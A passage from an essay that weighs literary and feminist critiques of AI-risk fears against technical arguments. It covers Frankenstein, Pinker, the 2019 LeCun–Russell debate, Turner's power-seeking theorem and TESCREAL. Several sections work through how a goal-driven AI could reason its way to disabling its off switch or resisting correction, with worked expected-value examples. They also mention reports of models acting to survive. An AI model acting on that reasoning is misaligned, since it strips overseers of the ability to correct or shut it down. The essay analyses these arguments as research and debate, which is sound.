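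These two morals lead to different advice about AI. If Frankenstein's mistake was to begin, we should not build a superintelligence, but if it was to run away, we may build one provided that we look after it. The French sociologist Bruno Latour (2012), in *Love Your Monsters*, drew the second conclusion about technology in general. He thought people confuse the monster with its maker, and that our real sin is to abandon our inventions, as though we had given up halfway through educating our children. He was criticizing an environmental movement that rejected new technologies. *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, an introduction by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank that published the essay, gives "Frankenfoods" and "Frankenfish" as examples of the fear he wanted to correct. A follower of Latour would probably oppose a permanent halt to AI development and ask companies to take lasting responsibility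 for their systems.

Clive Hamilton's *Love Your Scapegoats* answers Latour by rewriting the plot so that Victor is only a nervous assistant. The creature's real maker is Professor Waldman, the chemistry teacher, who does not run away and glories in what he has made. This is a good objection to Latour, because telling makers to love a dangerous thing more will not help if they are already proud of it. Neyrat's *The “Political Ecology” of Bruno Latour* also criticises Latour for promoting technological development. AI companies watch, correct and sell their models, so they do not closely resemble either Victor or Hamilton's Waldman. The charge of abandonment fits them best where they release a system and leave other people to deal with the effects.

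Eileen Hunt Botting accepts the reading of the novel as a story about neglect but gives it a firmer ethical basis. In *Artificial Life After Frankenstein*, she asks what people owe to the creatures they make, whether learning machines or genetically modified organisms, and what rights those creatures have. She told WBUR that she reads the novel as a study of the dangers of child abuse and that Shelley was not against science. She also cited Alan Turing's 1948 suggestion that people might train intelligent machines as they bring up children. Her reading implies that makers' duties begin when the system starts working.

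Her argument about rights also assumes that an AI can be wronged. Readers of the novel have little doubt that the creature can be, because it describes what hunger and rejection feel like. This is much less clear for a chatbot, because it has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings. Pearls and Irritations' *Why Frankenstein still matters in the age of AI* reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins became convinced, after three days of conversation, that the chatbot Claude was conscious, but uses Shelley's portrayal of consciousness to argue that AI cannot feel wonder or shame. The novel cannot settle this disagreement, because it never portrays a creature that talks like Frankenstein's but feels nothing. Hunt's concern with upbringing does not depend wholly on consciousness, though, since careless training could make a system dangerous to others even if the system cannot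 suffer.

### The companion Victor destroys

The interests of feminist critics and AI-risk researchers overlap most in the scene on Orkney, where Victor destroys the female companion he is making for the creature. Mellor reads it as showing a man's fear of a woman with her own will and desires. Victor imagines intelligent beings multiplying until humanity loses control, and Hunt, on WBUR, called this reasoning the superintelligence thought experiment, of the kind Nick Bostrom later made familiar. Hunt still considers the destruction of the companion tyrannical and cruel, however good Victor's intentions, because it sets off the killings that follow.

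Victor's reasons support both interpretations. Some concern whether the female creature would obey and whom she would find attractive, and he would hardly have worried about a second male in the same way. He also never considers making a companion who cannot bear children. But his main reason for caution is that he does not know what she will want, and any AI-risk researcher would give the same reason. He had been equally ignorant about the first creature and had gone ahead anyway. Mellor could say that he became careful only when he had to make a woman, but the simpler explanation is that the first creature had killed his brother by then.

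Victor's fear of descendants also applies to AI, although software doesn't reproduce sexually. People can copy a program in minutes, and a program with the right access can copy itself. Someone who worries about this may have absorbed various attitudes towards women, but software would be just as easy to copy without them. The novel therefore illustrates why the projection claim is difficult to establish by interpretation alone. A critic can show that Victor's fear contains sexual anxiety without showing that the fear is unfounded.

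### Female machines and del Toro's Victor

In *Helen A'Loy and Other Tales of Female Automata* (2020), Rachel Adams considers what happens to such fears when the machine is female. She is responding to Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who sorted stories about intelligent machines into four hopes and four matching fears. For example, people hope that machines will give them an easy life but fear becoming obsolete, and they hope for power over others but fear an uprising. Adams argues that hope and fear cannot be separated so neatly in stories about artificial women, where the same figure attracts and threatens. She also argues that giving assistants such as Siri and Alexa conventionally feminine qualities is a way of reconciling the hopes and fears, since a machine that sounds like an obliging woman seems less likely to take over.

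This makes her argument useful even to someone who thinks the danger is real. If a gentle voice calms people's fears without making the system any safer, companies can use it to win more trust than they have earned. Her argument is about how companies present machines and how people respond, so it gives no reason to expect such a system to rebel.

Kakoudaki finds a more disturbing version in the film *Ex Machina*. The inventor Nathan has built an artificial woman, Ava, and invites a young programmer to test her. Ava has learned from vast amounts of data about people, and she works out which kind of femininity will persuade the men to let her go. She escapes, leaving Nathan dead and the programmer locked in. Nobody thinks of testing Kyoko, Nathan's silent servant and lover, who turns out to be artificial too. The programmer and the audience take her for human because they recognise the stereotype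 of a submissive Asian woman. Kakoudaki's analysis combines Adams's interest in gender with Spivak's in race, and it suggests that a machine that has learned what people expect of women can use those expectations against them.

Guillermo del Toro's film *Frankenstein* (2025) brought the comparison with AI to a much larger audience. In an interview that WBUR replayed, del Toro said that he worried about "natural stupidity" more than artificial intelligence, and that he wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros". Hunt said that del Toro has called Mellor's work his Bible. He gives Victor an abusive father, and Victor abuses the creature in turn. He also adds a patron, the war profiteer Harlander, who pays for the experiments because he wants to live for ever. Harlander makes the story fit AI better, since Shelley's Victor has no investors and could have stopped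 at any time without explaining himself to anyone.

Reviewers and essayists disagreed about the film's lesson. Every's *Frankenstein is not your AI metaphor at least not like that* began with the obvious comparison between Victor and ambitious founders, but settled on the lesson that he built something and then ran from it. Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* said the film failed to engage with Shelley's questions at all. Audiences can find both abandonment and arrogance in the same film, which is a reason to be wary of treating either lesson as proved by the story.

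### What a novel can show about machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic AI-risk researchers, objected to arguments of this kind in "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007). He noted that people who discuss AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if these films were historical cases. But writers choose events for their effect on an audience, so even a hundred novels about machines that rebel would be no evidence of how often real machines would rebel. Yudkowsky also thought that a famous story can lead even people who reject it to start from its assumptions.

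His objection applies equally to the feminist readings when critics use them to make predictions. Shelley decided that misery would make her creature violent, but another novelist could have decided that it would make him humble, so the creature's history cannot show that a well-treated superintelligence would be safe. Finding sexism in *Frankenstein* also would not weaken the argument for AI risk, because that argument starts from the difficulty of specifying goals and from instrumental convergence.

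The usual reply is that stories influence what people try to build. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When OpenAI introduced a new conversational voice for ChatGPT in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Such anecdotes make it plausible that fiction shapes builders' ambitions, but they do not show how much. Stories may also affect AI directly, because they are in models' training data, but only experiments on trained models can show whether that matters. In either case, the fact that fiction may influence what happens does not make it evidence of what will happen.

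A novel can also draw attention to a neglected question. *Frankenstein* does this well for the period after a machine starts working, but it offers less help with answers. Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the remark that the novel captured people's fears about electricity but did not help anyone make better policies for it. The remark's writer worried that many critics of AI were doing the same.

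The literary scholar Michael Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, calls Shelley's creature the first modern superintelligence, because he goes from complete ignorance to reading and scheming in a few months and Victor can never outwit him. Falk thinks this figure has given the public "Frankenstein Syndrome", a fascination with brilliant machines that distracts from the harm done by stupid ones. He prefers an older story, Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, in which the knight Artegall has an iron servant, Talus, who punishes wrongdoers without mercy and obeys every order. Artegall gradually leaves more of the work to Talus, who ends up doing things the knight would never have done himself. The choice is clever because the story shows how people could lose control without any rebellion. However, Falk was confident that existing systems were too stupid to rebel because he was looking at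 image-recognition programs of the 2010s, and it would be unwise to assume the same of the AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026.

In an essay for Aeon, Hunt also used the novel to question the idea of runaway intelligence. She cited the engineer François Chollet, who argues that all intelligence is "fundamentally situational". In his view, intelligence consists in solving the problems of a particular kind of life, so a mind cannot grow cleverer without limit. Chollet's argument deserves an answer on its merits, but Shelley's creature is an odd example to support it, because he teaches himself to survive in a forest, masters a language by eavesdropping, and then outmanoeuvres his maker from the Alps to the Arctic.

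The creature's character at the start is the largest problem for the reading that blames neglect. According to World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?*, he is a product of machine learning because everything he knows comes from human beings. His politics and vocabulary do come from them, but he weeps from cold and pain before he knows a single word, and he enjoys the moon and the birds before he has met anybody who could teach him to. He also doesn't have to learn to want company. Kindness would probably have worked on him because he already had needs that it could meet.

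A developer cannot assume that a trained system has the creature's needs. It may have learned to talk like him without having those needs, or it may have acquired other aims that good treatment would not satisfy. A system with a badly chosen goal could also do harm without misery or grievance. Whether engineers could design a machine to care is a separate question, and Shelley gives them no method for it. Victor has only the creature's word that a companion would make him harmless, and he cannot check whether the promise is a trick.

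## The argument that the fear projects male psychology, and the reply

A reader who expects a computer to share the needs of Frankenstein's creature is projecting a living thing's wants onto a machine. Steven Pinker thinks people who fear an AI takeover make a similar mistake by assuming that AI would want to be in charge.

### Primates, elephants and the wish to dominate

Pinker's argument starts from the view that thinking is a kind of computation and wanting is a kind of feedback, in which a system compares the way things are with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. On this view, an engineer can build a system that thinks without giving it any particular goal. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker writes that human reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", and that people who fear AI have mistaken this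 bundle for intelligence itself.

In his 2015 answer, Pinker linked the wish to dominate to men. He found it telling that many technological prophets never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", solving problems without wanting to kill or rule anyone. He repeated the general argument in his book *Enlightenment Now*. In the passage that appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he says the fear owes more to Nietzsche's "will to power" than to a modern understanding of intelligence.

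Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador added evidence from animals in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight for rank but do not create the desire to fight. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. They suggested that if we had descended from elephants, we might think of intelligence mainly as something that helps us cooperate.

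The elephants are good evidence that a clever animal need not want to rule, but they are weaker evidence about machines. The essay's subtitle says that AI never needed to evolve and so did not develop a survival instinct. The AI researcher Alexander Turner pointed out on his website, TurnTrout, that this does not follow, because evolution may not be the only way to get such an instinct.

AI might also evolve, since companies keep the versions that do well and drop the rest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this competition would favour selfish systems. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, compares AI development to dog breeding. Breeders choose animals for usefulness and obedience, so selection need not make AI selfish unless the systems begin to reproduce without supervision.

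Many feminist theorists reject the argument's appeal to testosterone. The psychologist Cordelia Fine argued in *Testosterone Rex* (2017) that the hormone does not give men a fixed competitive nature, partly because its level responds to the situations people are in. Someone who agrees with her but still wants to make the argument would need to explain how cultures teach men to compete.

The phrase "female lines" is awkward even if Pinker is right about biology, because a machine with no evolutionary history has no more reason to be peaceable like the women in his argument than aggressive like the men. His example of women can show that intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate, but not which goals a machine will have.

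Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, used Pinker's argument as part of a broader case. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), he also argued that a takeover requires a long chain of events, any of which might fail, and that AI was developing slowly enough for people to add checks at each stage. In an article for *Skeptic*, he went further than Pinker and shifted the charge from the psychology in the stories to the sex of their writers, attributing the vengeful machines of these predictions to "the mostly male writers who concoct such dystopias".

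The Computer History Museum's *Panic and Privilege* makes a feminist version of the claim, based on the film critic Laura Mulvey's idea of the male gaze (1975) rather than on hormones. Mulvey argued that films tell stories from a man's point of view and soothe male viewers' anxieties by keeping women passive. *Panic and Privilege* reports that "AI" could easily replace "women" in many of Mulvey's sentences. On this reading, men are alarmed by AI because it is a powerful intelligence unlike their own. This may well explain the tone of some warnings, but a writer can make such substitutions with almost anything people fear.

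### Ted Chiang's version

Elon Musk once imagined an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and improves itself until it decides to cover the whole earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, and in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) asked why so many technologists do not. He thought it was because they already worked in companies that behave like the strawberry-picking AI. He argued that every start-up would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors, and that billionaires assume a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they didn't either. They have created "a devil in their own image", he wrote. Chiang did not think the warnings were a trick to distract the public from what technology companies do, because he would then have expected Mark Zuckerberg to give the loudest ones, and Zuckerberg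 was complacent about AI.

This explanation suits critical theorists better than Pinker's because it is about an institution. An executive of either sex can learn to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market rewards. In his 2023 New Yorker essay, quoted in the blog post *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), Chiang says that AI is dangerous to the extent that it makes capitalism more powerful, and that the real doomsday scenario is corporations using it to destroy the environment and the working class. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said on Klein's podcast that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

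The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to the 2017 essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that a company and a superintelligence could both pursue one measure at the expense of everything else. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he thought it strange to conclude from the resemblance that superintelligence is a fantasy. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody takes this as proof that engineers will never build one.

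Alexander was also wary of diagnosing projection because he had seen therapists get it badly wrong. A patient says she thinks her husband hates their children, the therapist decides she unconsciously hates them, and the husband turns out to be abusing them. To show how easy such diagnoses are to make, Alexander invented one in which physicists imagine stars that swallow everything around them because superstar scientists take up all the university's money. He added that Chiang had the history wrong, since the worry started with Nick Bostrom in Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the technology billionaires took it up later.

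The history makes it hard to attribute the whole fear to the habits of Silicon Valley. But Chiang also made two arguments that don't depend on anyone's psychology, and AI-risk researchers have answers to both. He said the idea of superintelligence is so vague that we could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. He also thought that a machine clever enough to take over the planet should be able to step back and consider whether covering it in strawberries was a good idea.

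### Goals without drives

These researchers agree that people should not read human motives into machines, and some said so before Pinker did. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky took his example from old science fiction magazines, whose covers often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and drew a monster that did too, without asking why a giant insect would want her. The example fits the feminist critique well, since it shows a man attributing his own desires to something alien. But Yudkowsky's conclusion also counts against Pinker's optimism, because a mind with a different origin from ours would lack our vices but would also lack pity, unless someone managed to put it there.

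Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, gave Shermer a similar answer. Builders destroy an ant colony because they want houses there and are much more powerful than the ants, not because they hate them. Shermer had also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost's view that an AI without feelings could not want anything. Torres replied with the researcher Olle Häggström's question of whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target. Torres has since become a fierce critic of the AI-risk movement.

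Bostrom named the two main ideas behind this reply. Under his orthogonality thesis, intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and it can serve almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. This answers Chiang's point about stepping back, because however carefully the strawberry machine reviewed its plan, it would judge the plan by the number of strawberries. The thesis does not show that a dangerous goal is likely.

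The thesis is also a problem for Pinker's later essay, where he calls the scenarios "self-refuting" because the AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. The machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still have a different goal, which Pinker's own separation of intelligence from goals allows. His stronger argument is that people would also have to be foolish enough to hand over control without testing how the system worked.

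The other idea, instrumental convergence, is that nearly any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself. Steve Omohundro set it out in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so if it plans ahead to play chess, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Omohundro's word "drives" may have encouraged the charge of projection, but he meant tendencies that come from planning and that designers would have to counteract. Besides survival and resources, Bostrom's list includes greater intelligence and better technology. All of these would help an agent whether its goal was to cure cancer or make paperclips. They would also help Chiang's mathematician, which could prove more theorems with more computers.

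Stuart Russell's version is about coffee. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it does not, and there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Suppose also that it can disable the switch at no cost. The robot compares the expected rewards:

- Leaving the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Disabling the switch: 1

A robot that picks the option with the higher expected reward disables the switch. Its designers can discourage this by subtracting a penalty, c, for disabling it. Disabling is then worth 1 − c, which is less than 0.9 only if c is greater than 0.1. In general, if the reward is R and the chance of being switched off is p, the penalty must be greater than p × R. If the designers later make the coffee worth 100, c must be greater than 10, so a penalty set just above 0.1 for the old reward is far too small.

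The calculation has no term for fear, ambition or testosterone, and the numbers are the same whoever designed the robot. So it is possible to predict that a machine will resist without imagining it as a man, though the calculation does not show that real machines will behave like the robot. The disagreement then becomes whether designers can choose the right penalty and apply it to everything they should.

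### The argument on Facebook in 2019

LeCun and Russell argued about this publicly in 2019, after LeCun posted the essay he had written with Zador. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, informally moderated. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments.

Russell began with a harsher version of the coffee example, in which the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will interfere. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" that required neither hatred nor a built-in survival instinct. LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them terrible objectives. He listed five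 reasons not to worry.

LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to resist being turned off, so you can turn it off. This is true if the job is a single cup, but the robot may already have disabled the person who would turn it off, and many useful jobs, such as keeping a company profitable, have no natural end.

LeCun also said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, just as nobody builds a car without brakes. The penalty c is such a safeguard. Russell answered that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. When LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell took this as proof of his point, because the company would not have changed the objective if it had been right.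 LeCun saw the change as an ordinary case of noticing a side effect and correcting it.

Each was right about something. Capable engineers had given an influential system a bad objective, and people were able to change it. Facebook's experience doesn't show whether they could have done so if the system had been able to anticipate and resist the correction.

LeCun's next safeguard was a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen problems appear, as societies do for people through education and law. But instrumental convergence implies that if a new objective would make the robot fetch less coffee, the robot has the same reason to prevent the change as it has to prevent a shutdown. LeCun thought machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can edit their objectives directly. Bengio agreed that this was an advantage, but he could not rule out a future system clever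 enough to prevent such edits. LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives for such a system. Bengio replied that when researchers use one network to judge another, the judge tends to be biased, and the system it judges can go wrong by optimising against it.

LeCun also argued that physics limits even the cleverest machine. A virus is far less intelligent than you are and can still kill you. Zador added that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation. In the coffee calculation, if resistance has a chance r of failing and leaving the robot without coffee, then disabling the switch has an expected value of 1 − r, which is better than leaving the switch alone only when r is less than 0.1. Zador's objection is therefore good against a clumsy kitchen robot but weaker against a system that plans better than the people trying to stop it, because greater ability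 would make r smaller.

Finally, LeCun proposed a second machine, designed only to neutralise the dangerous one. He said that, with similar computing power, it would always win because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell found the idea of defensive robots terrifying. Bengio took Russell's worry to be that the defenders would be armed and might have the wrong values too. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems, but this does not remove the need to give them the right objective.

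Zador doubted that killing people would often be the best solution. He compared it to being asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and choosing 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. He said we think of killing because humans so often resort to it. This repeats the projection claim, and it is a reasonable criticism of stories in which every machine becomes a murderer. But Zador had also said that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid, and people can lose control of a machine in this way without anyone being killed.

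LeCun also argued from animals, asking why orangutans don't try to dominate each other if goals that an agent works out for itself are as strong as built-in ones. But a solitary orangutan would gain little by ruling its neighbours, and it cannot plan a campaign to do so. LeCun also said that practically no AI system of the time was autonomous, since engineers trained each system in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. That was a fair description in 2019, but it is less reassuring now that companies run AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with access to other computers.

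In Bengio's summary, everything depended on whether people could deal with machines whose values were slightly wrong. He thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell did not want to take such a risk with human existence. Bengio also worried that a greedy person might deliberately release a dangerous AI. By this stage the dispute was mainly about how competent and careful engineers would be, and very little about male psychology.

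Russell proposed making machines uncertain about what people want instead of giving them fixed objectives. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.9 chance that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to its owner and a 0.1 chance that it would do harm worth −5, if the cup is poisoned, say, and that the owner would switch the robot off only in the harmful case. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9, because the owner prevents the harm. Disabling it has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even without a penalty for disabling it or any maternal instinct. But the result depends on the owner knowing when the coffee is dangerous and on the robot having the owner's interests as its goal.

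### What Turner proved

Russell's robot is one example, and a critic can ask how typical it is. Turner was working on a proof that would answer this question when the argument began on Facebook, and he later wished he had been months further ahead. He published the proof with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and other colleagues in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021).

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent must stay on to get the highest reward.

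Turner's definition of power uses the same kind of averaging. An agent's power in a given position is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged across many possible goals. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's expected reward is 1/2 if it is off and 3/4 if it stays on and takes the best of the three other outcomes.

The theorem extends this reasoning to more complicated environments. Suppose one action leaves an agent with a copy of every option another action would, plus some others. Then, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal. Shutdown usually removes nearly all options, so most of these assignments favour avoiding it.

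The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that it knows and follows the best plan for its rewards. The options must also have the right symmetry, so that one set contains a copy of the other. "Most" refers to all the possible ways of shuffling the rewards, but engineers do not choose goals by shuffling them, and this is the limitation that matters most for Pinker and LeCun. Turner thought *Don't Fear the Terminator* made at least one good point when it asked why the objective we choose must reward seeking power. His theorem shows that a careless choice is more likely to favour power than one might think, but not how carefully people will choose. In a later paper, he and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent plans perfectly and extended the result to other kinds of decision-makers.

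Turner has since added a note to the start of his TurnTrout review of the Facebook debate, warning against a more basic misconception, that a reward function specifies a system's goals. In training, a reward acts more like a setting that controls how strongly each example changes the system. It "chisels circuits into the AI", as he puts it, and a model rewarded for fetching coffee may not end up with coffee, or rewards, as its goal. A proof about the best plan for a given reward therefore does not show what a trained system will do.

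This caution weakens Russell's version of the AI-risk argument. It also weakens LeCun's answer, because if rewards do not specify goals, adding a safeguard to the reward does not guarantee that the system will adopt the safeguard as a goal. Turner thought both sides should have been debating how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that training would produce systems that seek power. Experiments on trained models can help answer the second question, which mathematics alone cannot settle.

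### Pinker and Aaronson on superintelligence

All of this assumes a machine could become powerful enough for its goals to matter so much. Pinker questions that too. He debated it in writing with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI and published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker again objected to imagining that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", but most of his argument was about the word "intelligence". He thinks of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each suited to particular goals and surroundings. He said engineers will build better and better gadgets, but no all-purpose superintelligence.

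Aaronson admitted he could not define superintelligence, but he thought he could describe something nearly everyone would call superintelligent. His example was a computer simulation of Albert Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. If it started with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours. He thought thousands of copies, along with similar simulations of other great scientists and writers, would quickly become the leading intellectual force on earth.

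Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein's remedy for war was a world government, and producing that advice in seconds would not have improved it. Pinker also doubted that speed would help science as much as Aaronson supposed. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster makes little difference, and experiments in laboratories and particle accelerators would still take just as long. Aaronson replied in the comments that the mind he was speeding up was already as good as Einstein's at finding shortcuts through the possible theories. This convincingly answers the objection about searching. Experiments would still cause delays, although a thousand Einsteins could presumably make better use of each result.

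The debate continued a month later in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could imagine and recognise but no real physiology could produce together. Aaronson answered that this was a claim about what is physically possible, not about whether the idea makes sense. As for physical limits, he saw no reason to think that human brains were near them, since the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply had kept brains small. He then asked what would happen when machines could do everything important better than we can, and whether we should still call them tools.

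Pinker's view of intelligence gives him a better defence than the point about alpha males. If no system can be good at more than a few things, people will be able to stop it however strange its goals are. But some of his evidence is out of date. In 2022 he wrote that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. People now use its successors for both, and a single model can also write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. This makes it harder to maintain that each kind of task needs its own gadget, though it does not prove Aaronson's case, since the same models can still fail at things most people find easy.

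### Coffee again in 2026

The disagreement about motives was still going on in April 2026, when Quanta Magazine published *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* Geoffrey Hinton had told a London audience in July 2025 that chatbots "want to survive like we do", based on an experiment in which researchers had instructed a model to pursue its goal at all costs. When the magazine questioned him, he instead gave Omohundro's argument that an intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, even if nobody gives it survival as a goal. This argument does not need the comparison with human wants, which is open to Pinker's objection.

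Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also rejected the argument about subgoals. She said that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop him. Citing Chiang, she said she thinks the idea of a single-minded machine describes a corporation better than it describes intelligence. She is right about people, but people who fetch coffee also want to keep their friends and stay out of prison, and few of them could seize the world's resources if they tried. Whether a machine would be similarly restrained depends on its other goals and its abilities, as LeCun and Russell had already found.

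Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* similarly objects that instrumental convergence compares AI too closely with living things. It says that properly designed systems have conditional goals, which people control from outside, so the systems need not develop ambitions of their own. Russell would agree about properly designed systems, but he doubts that the field's usual methods will produce them.

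The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further than Mitchell. He told Quanta Magazine that a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a living body, which maintains itself and can fall apart. A chatbot has nothing at stake, because its words don't affect whether it continues to exist. For a system with such a body, survival would come before anything its owners wanted, so it could not be a mere subgoal. A robot of this kind might refuse a dangerous trip to Mars.

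This is a plausible account of what it takes to care about staying alive, but the robot in Russell's example disables the switch without caring about anything in Di Paolo's sense. Mitchell herself accepted that a system can be dangerous without having real desires. She said that if people give AI systems access to their bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

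## The argument that the fear puts powerful men's worries first

Someone who accepts that an AI could do great harm without wanting anything may still object that too much of the discussion of AI is about a takeover. This priority claim is that fear of superintelligence takes attention, money, laws or credibility away from people whom AI already harms. These are four separate charges, and some are much better supported than others.

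### Who gets heard

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, brought the claim to a large audience in "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", a New York Times essay of June 2016. She thought that warnings by Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, which had attracted millions of dollars and inspired many conferences, distracted people from discrimination that was already happening. One of her examples was software that estimated how likely defendants in Florida were to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the software was about twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as white ones. Another was a study in which Google showed advertisements for highly paid jobs to men more often than to women. Crawford observed that the people talking most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men. She suggested that the biggest threat to them might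 be "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced bias had more immediate things to fear.

Later that year, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made a similar complaint about research, arguing in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI, where dozens of speakers described useful applications, such as spotting early signs of skin cancer.

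The harms in Crawford's essay were real and well documented. She had less evidence that people neglected them because of talk about superintelligence. ProPublica published its investigation a month before her essay, and computer scientists then spent years arguing about what would make such predictions fair. That research grew quickly in the same years that superintelligence became a respectable worry. It might have grown faster without the competition, but nobody has shown this.

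The charge about credibility draws on the case of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger of machines more intelligent than people. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's team on AI ethics, had lost their jobs there more than two years earlier, after a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models. When CNN asked Hinton about such concerns, he said that they "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who had herself organised protests at Google, told Fast Company that Hinton was on an "autumn-years redemption tour" and had not shown up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking real risks. She took his remark to mean that present harms were not existential to him, because he was rich and they did not affect his life.

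Whittaker was right that the world listened to Hinton as it had not listened to the women. His sex may not be the main reason, since he had won computing's highest award and newspapers would have preferred him to almost any younger researcher. But he won that award for making neural networks work, which does not make him an authority on whose suffering matters most. Her guess about his motives is weaker, because even if being rich had made him lose interest in other people's problems, he could still be correct about a problem that would affect everyone.

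### Money and the meaning of safety

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who had once defended the case for AI risk, published a paper in the journal First Monday about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They traced the goal to seven overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to improve human beings, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, and longtermists think the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics.

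Gebru and Torres allege that much of the funding for AGI comes from billionaires who sympathise with one or more of these movements, and that the billionaires' idea of a good future then determines what gets built. They also say that companies use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to appear legitimate and to avoid answering for discriminatory products and for the power they accumulate.

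Their historical evidence supports the connection with eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. But a movement's origins do not settle what its members believe decades later. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary for general readers, puts more emphasis on the fact that the people building AGI cannot agree on what it is. Globaia also cautions that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper is about the ideologies driving the race, not the beliefs of everyone in the field.

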